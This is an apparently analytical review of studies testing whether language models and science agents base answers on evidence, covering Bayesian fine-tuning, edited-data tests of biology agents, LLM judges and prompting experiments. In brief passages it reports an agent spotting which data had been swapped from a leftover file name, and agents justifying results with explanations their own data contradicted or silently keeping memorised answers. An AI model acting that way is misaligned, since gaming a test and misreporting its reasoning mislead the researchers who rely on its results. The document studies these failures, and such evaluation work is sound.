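Training may have more effect than instructions. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds. In each round the model chose one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learned which one the user preferred. It had to infer the user's tastes from this feedback. The researchers could calculate the ideal performance exactly because there were only 624 possible users. A program that applied Bayes' rule was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

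The language models hardly improved from round to round. After five rounds, the three models the researchers later trained were right 37% or 38% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51%, and human participants 47%. Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor extending the test to 30 rounds meaningfully improved the models' results. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

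The researchers then trained each of the three models on 6,240 conversations, which took about an hour per model. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
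|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models learned more from the program's guesses than from the correct answers. This is because an early correct answer often depends on tastes that nobody could have known yet, whereas the program's guess is always the best one on the evidence so far. Gemma trained only on flights, but its accuracy also rose on other tasks, from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at choosing real products in an online shop.

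It is harder to say whether the training created a capability or brought out a latent one. Qiu and colleagues found some sign of latent knowledge in Gemma before the training. They asked it to rate how much the user cared about each feature, then had a program choose a flight from those ratings. The program was right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for Gemma's own recommendations. So Gemma had picked up a little about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations, but 48% is still far below the 76% it reached after training.

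In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal states of the same Gemma models to read the probabilities that Bayes' rule would assign to the user's possible tastes. The probes found almost nothing in the untrained model, but they recovered good approximations from the middle layers of the model trained on the Bayesian program's guesses. That model's recommendations also did not depend on the order of the evidence.

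To check whether the model used these internal estimates, the researchers replaced them with estimates for a user with different tastes. They scored how well its recommendations changed when the new tastes required it and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on the Bayesian guesses scored 0.77 out of 1, and the one trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance. When the researchers transferred estimates from the first model into the second, the second model's score rose to 0.61. The Bayesian training had therefore improved both the model's estimates and its use of them.

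Tsvilodub and colleagues still conclude that the trained model is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker", because its internal estimates are imperfect and only partly guide its decisions. In the coin experiment, the models could already pool counts and only had to write them down. A traveller's tastes don't come as a count, and the untrained Gemma had very little ability to infer them that a prompt could bring out. Qiu and colleagues did not test this kind of training on models already trained to reason in words, which may have learned more of the skill in other ways.

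## Testing whether an answer follows from the evidence

With coins and flights, researchers could calculate the ideal answer and measure how far a model fell short of it. Nobody can do that for the town council's question, or for most questions in science, but a tester can still check whether the answer depends on the evidence at all. An answer is evidence-grounded if the model still gives it when the tester only rearranges the evidence, stops giving it when the tester removes the evidence, and gives the opposite answer when the tester changes the evidence to support the opposite conclusion.

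For the council, this means also leaving out the figures for the other junctions, in addition to rewording the facts and changing those figures. If the model's answer expressed doubt about the new layout because of those figures, leaving them out should remove the reason for doubt.

### Two agents with the same transcript

Zhang and Li ran tests of this kind in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, the study of biology agents mentioned at the start. They first proved that no one can tell from a single transcript whether its answer is grounded in the evidence.

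For any run in which an agent analyses a data file and returns an answer, we can imagine two agents, one responsive and one stubborn, that would both produce that run. They write the same code, get the same output, and give the same explanation and answer. If someone reversed the evidence in the file, the responsive agent would change its answer and the stubborn agent would keep it. A judge who sees only the original run must give both agents the same score, although only the responsive agent's answer is grounded in the evidence.

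The proof is short because it only requires that both agents be possible. It applies to any text the agent writes, including an orderly chain of thought, but not to a judge who can also inspect the network. It also doesn't show that stubborn agents are common. If nearly every real agent that wrote a careful analysis were responsive, reading transcripts would work well enough in practice.

### Editing the data

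To test whether an answer follows from the evidence, Zhang and Li used BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. Each question comes with the study's data, which the agent analyses by writing and running code. For each question, they registered in advance a statistic that decides the answer, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a certain gene. Only 22 of the 193 questions could be decided this way, and the data did not support the official answer for four of those, which left 18 questions.

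They then made three edited versions of each question's data:

- In the preserved version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples.
- In the withdrawn version, they deleted the gene or cells in question, or made the candidate answers equal.
- In the reversed version, they swapped or moved values, or removed cells, so that the data supported a different option.

They recomputed the statistic on every edited file to confirm that it still gave the old answer, gave no answer, or gave the new one. They had chosen the statistic beforehand, so they could not pick one to suit the results. They also passed every file, including the originals, through the same program, because during development one agent had discovered a swap by reading an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

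Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of runs that pass three conditions at once. With E for the original data, E₀ for the withdrawn version, E′ for the reversed version, a( ) for the agent's answer, c for the official answer and c′ for the one the reversed data support,

EGA = P[a(E) = c, and (a(E₀) ≠ c or the agent says the data can't decide), and a(E′) = c′]

The middle condition is lenient because an agent can meet it by switching to another wrong answer for no good reason. A stricter variant counts only an explicit statement that the data don't support an answer. On the preserved version, the Claude agents' answers matched the originals 98% of the time, at least as often as two runs on identical data matched each other, so shuffling the files did not itself change the answers.

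### One question followed through

One question asks which gene served as a marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. Six agents answered the question in 16 runs.

| Version of the data | Answer the data support | Answers in 16 runs |
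|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| Cells and genes shuffled | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| PECAM1 deleted | None | PECAM1 in all 16, but 3 also said the data could not decide |
| Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | PAX7 in 5, PECAM1 in 11 |

Accuracy is 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 19% because only the three runs that flagged the deletion also meet every other condition. All three came from Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the study. The larger Opus 5.5 identified PECAM1 as missing from the file but still selected it, calling it "the only option left".

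Answering by elimination can be reasonable. The deletion removed the evidence for PECAM1 but left the evidence against the other three, so an agent that checked those three in the data was reasoning from some evidence. Two runs of GPT-5.6-Terra fit this pattern because they kept PECAM1 after the deletion but switched to PAX7 after the swap. Neither run earns credit on the measure. The other eleven runs kept PECAM1 under both edits, as expected if the agent was relying on memory.

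### What the agents did

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models were 95% accurate with the files and 83% accurate with just the question and some background, so the files added only 12 points. The agents followed reversed evidence in 61% of runs, which is a large part of why their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
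|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (scaffold running Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

Haiku, the least accurate agent, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from the lenient condition, because when evidence was withdrawn, it often changed its answer without mentioning that anything was missing. Under the strict variant, every agent scores between 17% and 28%. With only 18 questions, the differences between agents are uncertain (Sonnet's 52% could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 74%), but the gap between accuracy and grounding is far too large to be due to chance.

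Some of the failures occurred because agents had to pick an option even when the data no longer supported one. After a withdrawal, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data did not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the official answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the agents chose it in 57% of withdrawn runs and never on intact data. The credit they earned for the official answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. A good part of the apparent indifference to missing evidence therefore came from an obstacle in the test, of the kind Millière and Rathkopf call an auxiliary factor. The extra option helped much less when the evidence was reversed, where the data do support an answer.

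An agent that gives the same answer after the data are withdrawn may still have used the data in the original run, and fallen back on memory only when they were gone. Philosophers who study what it is to hold a belief for a reason have long worried about beliefs with more than one sufficient reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares them to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the one would be enough to hold it up. If the table stays up when someone removes the middle leg, that leg may still have been bearing weight. Kevin McCain proposes setting the other causes aside and seeing whether the reason is enough by itself. For an agent, that means removing the memory and leaving the data.

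### Hiding the names of the genes

Zhang and Li did roughly this for ten of the questions by replacing every gene's name with a meaningless code in both the data and the question. The numbers in the files stayed the same, and the registered statistic supported the same options as before. The table gives the averages for the three Claude models.

| | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
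| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Without the names, the agents could do little better than guess unless they opened the files. When they opened them, they were right about as often as when the names were showing. An agent that couldn't do the analysis would have dropped towards 27% even with the data. The same agents also followed reversed evidence in nearly every run, so their failures with the names showing were not caused by an inability to do the analysis. Under the working definition this is a latent capability, though an unusual one in that removing information from the prompt brought it out.

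Two points complicate the explanation that prior knowledge had been overriding the data. Zhang and Li acknowledge that hiding the names also removes other cues that a familiar word carries. And across the full set of questions, agents followed reversals in 62% of runs where they had known the answer without data and 57% where they had not, whereas one would expect the first figure to be lower if knowledge were the obstacle. I would trust the experiment with hidden names more than this comparison, because the experiment used the same questions twice, while the comparison is across different questions, which may differ in difficulty.

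The researchers also tried four synthetic problems in statistical genetics, where the agents had little to remember and their performance was limited mainly by their analysis. Opus 5.5 passed 42% of the time, Sonnet 5 passed 17% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 never passed. Even so, the agents' answers followed changes in the data about as consistently as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed with each other. On one problem, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87, and the true value was −2.40. The grader gave both answers zero, the same score as an agent that had ignored the swap.

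### What judges reward

Many developers now have a language model grade an agent's whole transcript, hoping to catch right answers reached through bad reasoning. Zhang and Li gave such judges the question, the official answer and a condensed record of the run, without telling them that the data had been edited to reverse the evidence. They measured how often a run that followed the reversed evidence outscored one that didn't, counting a tie as half a win. A judge with no preference would get 0.5 on this measure.

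Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 as a judge and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.10, about the same as matching answers against the key (0.11). The judges nearly always rated the run that ignored the reversal higher, even though they had the agent's analysis. With added instructions that matching the official answer was not sufficient and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low, Claude's score rose to 0.83 and GPT's to 0.73. The judges could evidently compare an answer with the analysis behind it, but had been grading agreement with the key because that was the natural reading of the task.

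### When keeping the old answer is correct

An agent that gives the same answer after the evidence is reversed may still be weighing that evidence properly. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that PECAM1, not PAX7, is the endothelial marker, and the file favours PAX7 by 20 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall to 99/20, or about 5 to 1, still favouring PECAM1. The agent's confidence should fall from 99% to about 83%, but its answer should stay the same. That unchanged answer would count as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy.

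Thousands of cells don't make a file more reliable if someone mislabelled a column, because the label is then wrong for every cell. If there is a 5% chance of such a mistake, the file can't provide evidence much stronger than 20 to 1. If the chance is one in a thousand, the evidence is about 1,000 to 1, and the agent should switch to PAX7 at odds of about 10 to 1. So the objection depends on the agent's prior odds and the chance of a corrupted file, and the experiment fixed neither. The wording of the question also supports the objection, because which marker "was used" is a fact about a published study that no edit to the file can change.

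Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology. They reply that such a scientist would be expected to mention the conflict, and most runs that kept the official answer never did. They also point to reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types. If distrust explained the failures, agents should follow these reversals much more often, but they followed them in 67% of runs, compared with 61% overall.

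These replies are good but not conclusive. Agents that kept the official answer after a reversal claimed full support from the data in only 13% of runs, compared with 84% for agents that followed the reversal. Many of the agents that kept the official answer had therefore apparently noticed a mismatch without explaining it. Some agents also did exactly what the objection defends. In one reversal, the researchers moved the activity of RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein, from the eye's rod cells to its cones. Sonnet found the gene far more active in cones, correctly concluded that the column the researchers had altered "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology.

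The experiment with hidden names doesn't answer the objection either. An agent that weighed evidence perfectly would also follow reversals much more often once the names were gone, because it would no longer have strong prior odds for the data to overcome. The rise from 58% to 93% shows that the agents could analyse the data, but not that they were wrong to overrule it when they knew what the genes were.

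Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put the problem in general terms. They consider a model that answers from a supplied text and from its own knowledge, and score it by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Let π be the share of supplied texts that are right. Any rule fixed in advance, such as "follow the text", has the score

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

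where S(1) is its score when the text is right and S(0) its score when the text is wrong. This is a straight line. A rule that scores 70 on right texts and −60 on wrong ones, which is typical of the text-following methods they tested, scores 57 if 90% of texts are right and −34 if only 20% are. The best possible score for someone who knows π is a curve that never falls below any of these lines, so a fixed rule loses to it wherever the rule isn't exactly optimal.

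Measuring how strongly the text disagrees with the model's own knowledge doesn't show which is wrong, because the disagreement is just as large either way. One method Pham Van and Tran tested favours the text in proportion to the disagreement. On questions the model could answer correctly without the text, this method gave wrong answers for 70% of the misleading texts, compared with 20% when the model read the text normally.

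"Follow the data" is also a fixed rule. An agent that always obeyed it and analysed data competently would have excellent evidence-grounded accuracy, but it would also accept every corrupted file. The measure therefore tests whether an answer depends on the supplied data, which is only part of weighing evidence. Zhang and Li need only that part for their main argument. A benchmark score is supposed to show that an agent derived its conclusion from the data. If the agent would have given the same answer to the opposite data, its correct answer isn't evidence that it did so, even if keeping that answer was sensible. A test of weighing evidence would have to vary the strength of the contrary data, or tell the agent how often such files are wrong, and check whether its answer switches at about the right point.

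The objection is much weaker when the prompt specifies which source to trust. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) edited a database of football players, clubs and countries, and told models to use only the tables provided. GPT-5.4-Mini read single altered values as accurately as real ones. Its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower on the altered database when a question required linking several tables, and 19 points lower when the question also required comparing or ordering records by date. The models often justified their mistakes with real-world facts. The pattern was less regular in weaker models, and the 19-point difference amounts to only 14 of 74 questions, but it suggests that models rely more on familiar facts as the reasoning gets longer, even when they have no reason to prefer them. The models answered without a chain of thought, which may have increased the effect.

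### Right results with wrong explanations

An answer can also change with the data while its explanation is wrong. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) had agents study a simulated light sensor buried in ice to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models, the agent reached a result that held up where it had been tested but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted.

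Three of the Claude runs misinterpreted the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents explained that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. Muons actually produce the sharper burst, with 37% of their light arriving in the first nanosecond, compared with 17% for electrons. The electrons' share was higher because their events contained about eight times as much light, so a few late arrivals lengthened the events and more of the light fell within the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event had only about four particles of light, the difference disappeared.

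If someone had swapped the labels on the two particles, these agents would presumably have reported the opposite result. They would then have passed a reversal test even though they misunderstood what they had measured.

An agent that responds to evidence on one claim may still ignore it on the next. In another five runs, Eulig added a deliberately false statement about the particles to the prompt, and all five agents rejected it after checking the data. One of them then chose a different measure and justified it by claiming that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although the figure in its own table was 6.7.

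Eulig tests the agent's explanation by using it to predict the result at a distance the agent had not used as support, then running the simulation there. This exposed four of the seven bad explanations. Eulig found the other three only by recomputing a measure already known to be sound, and nobody would have such a measure in a real discovery. Eulig also classified the runs alone and designed the checks afterwards, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many future cases the checks would catch. A wrong explanation will still pass the prediction test if it happens to predict correctly at every distance tested.

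### The limit of testing behaviour

More edits and more distances would catch more of these cases, but they could never catch the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, and the machine stores them all. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one and types its next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

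Reversing the data exposes the stubborn agent in Zhang and Li's proposition, but Block's machine matches an intelligent speaker on every possible input, so no edit would expose it. An equivalent for the biology questions would be a table of every data file that could fit on a computer, with a good scientist's answer beside each. The table would have perfect evidence-grounded accuracy without analysing anything.

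Block's machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether such a machine could actually exist. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities for an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the counterexample, arguing that if the machine lacks intelligence, this is because of its linguistic behaviour and not its inner processes.

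Physical limits matter more than logical ones when testing real systems. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) works out how much information any region of space can store and how fast information can travel. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) concludes from these limits that a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most. Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence of what goes on inside a machine without defining it. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends behavioural tests on this ground, while granting that some of them could not distinguish Block's machine from one that has the ability being tested.

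Language models are unlikely to be lookup tables, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) finds that view highly implausible for the models it discusses. A lookup table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain. If an agent has never before seen a file with PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped, and still answers PAX7, it can't have retrieved that answer from a list.

An agent could use a shortcut that happens to work on both the original and the edited data. On the tendon question, it might pick whichever gene is most active in endothelial cells without comparing them with other cells. Depending on the numbers in the file, this could give the right answer both before and after the swap. A tester who suspected this could raise the activity of PDGFRB by the same large amount in every cell. The correct answer would still be PECAM1, but an agent using the shortcut would switch to PDGFRB.

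## What changes when a model is told to weigh the evidence

Zhang and Li edited the data and kept the agents' instructions the same, so a different test is needed to find out what changing the instruction to "weigh the evidence" does on the same data. Almost no one has published a test of that exact phrase, but several researchers have tested similar instructions, from a request for pros and cons to a prompt that guides an agent through each step of a scientific inference.

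### Four steps for finding a reaction mechanism

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave agents a simulated chemical reaction, in which a catalyst turns one substance into another, and 20 candidate mechanisms for it. In some mechanisms the catalyst has to be activated first, and in others it gradually stops working. In each of five rounds, the agent chose the starting concentrations for an experiment. Software then simulated the experiment, fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data collected so far, and reported to the agent how well each one fitted. The study used 200 reactions.

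The standard prompt already asked for some care. It told the agent to keep every mechanism that still had support, and to prefer experiments that would separate many candidates at once. A second prompt spelled out four steps:

1. State which mechanisms the latest results leave plausible.
2. Name the specific feature on which those mechanisms differ.
3. Design an experiment that tests this feature.
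4. Predict what each leading mechanism would produce in that experiment.

Two language models graded the agents' written reasoning on each step. In one pair of examples under the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 considered the same four mechanisms. Gemini identified that one of them needs a second molecule of the starting material, proposed an experiment with very little starting material, and predicted that the reaction would stall if that mechanism were correct. Mistral added some of the product, which had little to do with the difference it had identified, and made only vague predictions. Gemini got full marks for design and prediction, and Mistral got half marks.

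The average grade for predictions rose in all nine models tested when they were given the four-step prompt. Grades for experiment design changed less and did not always rise. The table shows the changes in accuracy, each with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Standard prompt | Four-step prompt | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 57.0% | −4.0 (−12.0 to 3.5) |
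| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% | 54.5% | −3.0 (−11.5 to 5.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% | 46.5% | −5.5 (−13.5 to 3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 46.5% | −0.5 (−9.5 to 8.0) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% | 51.3% | +4.5 (−4.0 to 13.6) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% | 39.5% | −4.0 (−12.0 to 4.0) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% | 37.6% | −4.1 (−13.2 to 4.6) |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 38.0% | −4.0 (−11.5 to 3.5) |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 41.0% | +1.5 (−6.5 to 9.5) |

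(The changes use only reactions with valid results under both prompts, so two of them differ slightly from a simple subtraction.)

Every interval includes zero, so the study doesn't show that the prompt improved any model's accuracy or that the two prompts are equally good. One interval runs from −4 to 13.6, so a substantial gain is still possible. But seven of the nine changes are negative and the average change is about −2 points, so a large benefit across all of these models is unlikely.

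The grades for predictions could easily have improved without better reasoning. To get full marks, an agent had to name observable consequences "such as curvature, early slowdown, or final conversion", and the four-step prompt lists all three among its examples. The graders never saw how the experiment turned out, so an agent that followed the prompt would get a good grade even if its predictions were wrong. Two chemists checked some of the grades and mostly agreed with those for predictions, but they checked only text written under the standard prompt.

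Accuracy here is the share of runs in which the true mechanism fits the data best after the fifth experiment. The agent never gives a final answer. It only decides which evidence to collect, and the software weighs that evidence. Five experiments spread evenly over the possible concentrations, regardless of the results, gave 46.5% accuracy, about the same as GPT-5.4. The study therefore tests how well agents plan experiments more than how well they draw conclusions from them.

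Kuroki and colleagues also ran two models without the definitions of the mechanisms, giving the agents only the labels M1 to M20 and how well each fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 57.5% to 44.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best agent in the study, scored 60.5% without the definitions and 61.0% with them. It explored more widely without them, so it may have switched to a different strategy that worked equally well. Still, this is a reason to doubt that its experiments were good because of its careful comparisons of mechanisms.

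### Whether the scaffold matters

Based on their study of scientific agents, Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds alone can't fix the way agents handle evidence, and that developers will have to train the models differently. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the study's 619 annotated tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

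That is a strict standard for a long task. An agent that collected 20 results and had only a 5.5% chance of overlooking each one would fail it 68% of the time. The rate was also highest (82%) in tasks that mainly carry out a known procedure, where some results may need no response, and lowest (60%) in tasks that test hypotheses. Even so, 60% is high for tasks whose purpose is to learn from the results.

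Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces and was also one of the three models tested. On a sample of 25 traces, its labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts' labels matched each other. This is reassuring, although the sample is small.

The argument about scaffolds relies on a statistical model of what predicts success. The researchers first tested each model's knowledge and reasoning in each field with diagnostic questions. Measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the statistical model explained, the scientific field and the breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the model inside the agent.

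These percentages depend on how much each factor varied in the study. The three models differ widely in reasoning ability, but the two scaffolds were fairly similar. In one, the model wrote out its reasoning together with its requests to use tools, and in the other it made the requests in a structured format. The small percentage for the scaffolds therefore doesn't show that scaffolds matter little in general. The result suggests that asking these three models to write out their reasoning made little difference. It can't show what an instruction to look for contrary evidence would do, because neither scaffold was designed to test one.

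In a second experiment, the researchers gave the agents much more than an instruction. The agents received part of the record of an earlier run on the same task, including its reasoning and tool results, and continued from there. For routine procedures, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve on the usual success rate. For identifying unknown ions or molecules and for planning a chemical synthesis, the agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

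This is fairly strong evidence that giving these models a good start doesn't enable them to finish a hard problem, but weaker evidence about the effect of instructions. The first two steps of an investigation often just collect data, and an agent that continues from there may still misjudge everything that follows. The experiment didn't include an instruction such as "Before you conclude, say what each result implies for each hypothesis", which would apply at the later steps, where the agents went wrong, though it might not have worked.

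### Newer models choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Some of these models are much newer than the three that Ríos-García and colleagues tested. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

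Good first ideas probably don't fully explain how well models do on this test, since 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 still improved their solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. Still, a model with good first ideas could do well without learning much from its results.

However, the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. In Griffin and Tversky's terms, it attended to the strength of its evidence and neglected the weight. So a model can be very good at deciding what to try next and still judge poorly how much a result should count.

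Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and compared the predictions with the real scores. This tests prediction better than grading how specific the predictions sound. The models closed about half the gap between simply repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that chance variation allows.

Two changes to the scaffold had no clear effect. In one, Opus 5.0 had to produce at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. In these runs it often wrote down numerical predictions and criteria for abandoning an experiment in advance, and it was 1.38 times as efficient as before (0.86 to 2.18). In the other, a single agent designed and ran the experiments, and it did about as well as two agents that split the work. These results agree with Ríos-García and colleagues about scaffolds, but the intervals are too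 wide to rule out a gain of more than 60%.

### Pros and cons, and Bayes' rule, in forecasts

Forecasting comes closer to the council's problem, because a forecaster has to combine considerations that have no agreed weights. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company would go bankrupt before the end of the year. They used four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured accuracy with the Brier score,

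Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only a forecast (the comparison) | | 13.4 points |
| Reasons for and against | −0.009 | 15.2 points |
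| How often similar events have happened | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Several answers, then a choice of the best | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

In the main analysis, only the last two changes were too large to explain by chance, and both made the forecasts worse. Asking for reasons for and against, the closest prompt here to "weigh the evidence", made no reliable difference. In a simpler analysis, asking how often similar events had happened had small benefits.

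The Bayesian prompt told models to start from a prior probability and update it on specific information. It made their forecasts bolder and so much less accurate that they lost most of their advantage over always saying 50%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have been imitating Bayesian updating without being able to do it.

That could be right, but the set-up allows another explanation. The prompt contained a question and no evidence, and the models' training data ended months before the events. A model told to update on specific information, when it has none, must use what it learned in training or make something up. Each invented detail then pushes the forecast further from 50%. The same prompt might do less harm, or even help, if it came with relevant facts.

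A second round combined the more promising prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No combination reliably improved the forecasts. One prompt, written by expert human forecasters, had models estimate the odds under several related assumptions and then give a final estimate. It made the forecasts worse by 0.023.

### Asking for calibrated confidence, or for doubt

Instructions of this kind help most clearly in mathematics. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked for habits associated with correct answers in 15,282 responses from 15 open models. Responses were far more likely to be correct if their confidence matched the strength of their reasoning. Part of this association may be circular, because the language model that labelled the responses could see the right answer, and confidence looks justified to a reader who knows the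 answer is right. Models trained to reason often expressed doubt, but expressions of doubt were associated with slightly lower accuracy.

The researchers then turned these habits into instructions for a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In one prompt, they told it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant area of knowledge, and notice when information was missing. In another, they told it to express doubt at every step.

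| Questions | No added instruction | Calibrated confidence | Doubt at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8% | 90.6% | 80.2% |
| Mathematics from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 58.4% | 62.0% | 46.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 49.1% | 49.8% | 45.6% |

The gains on the two sets of mathematics questions are statistically significant, even though developers had already trained this model to reason. So OpenAI's advice that users don't need to tell such models to "think step by step" may not apply to more specific instructions.

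The reason the prompt worked is less clear. On MATH-500, the share of responses with well-matched confidence rose only from 58.6% to 62.0%, while the share that expressed doubt fell from 55.0% to 33.8%. The prompt may have helped mainly by making the model hesitate less, but on the MMLU-Pro questions accuracy rose even though doubt became slightly more common. Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because each prompt changed several things at once.

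The second prompt matters for the council because telling a model to weigh the evidence may also make its replies more cautious. Here, extra caution at every step lowered accuracy on all three question sets, though the drop on the science questions could be due to chance.

### Whether models follow instructions about their reasoning

An instruction can fail because the model lacks the ability to follow it, or because the model has the ability but doesn't follow it. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with a rule for how to write the reasoning, such as a language to use, a word limit, or a ban on commas. The models followed the rule in 15.6% of their reasoning traces, compared with 57.3% of the time when the same rules applied to the reply instead. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model reasoned in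 capital letters when told to.

If "weigh the evidence" works like these rules, a reasoning model might reach its verdict as usual and follow the instruction only when writing the reply.

However, Kwon and colleagues tested only rules about language, length and format, which have little to do with solving the problem and may conflict with how the models learned to reason. Models seem to follow instructions about content more reliably. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step, between 94% and 99% of its responses expressed doubt. If an instruction has no effect, researchers should therefore check whether the model followed it before drawing conclusions about what the model can do.

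### "Be unbiased" and "consider the opposite"

Psychologists have found that the wording of instructions to weigh evidence matters a great deal for people. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed students with firm views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in this situation tend to find fault with the study they disagree with and become more convinced of their existing view.

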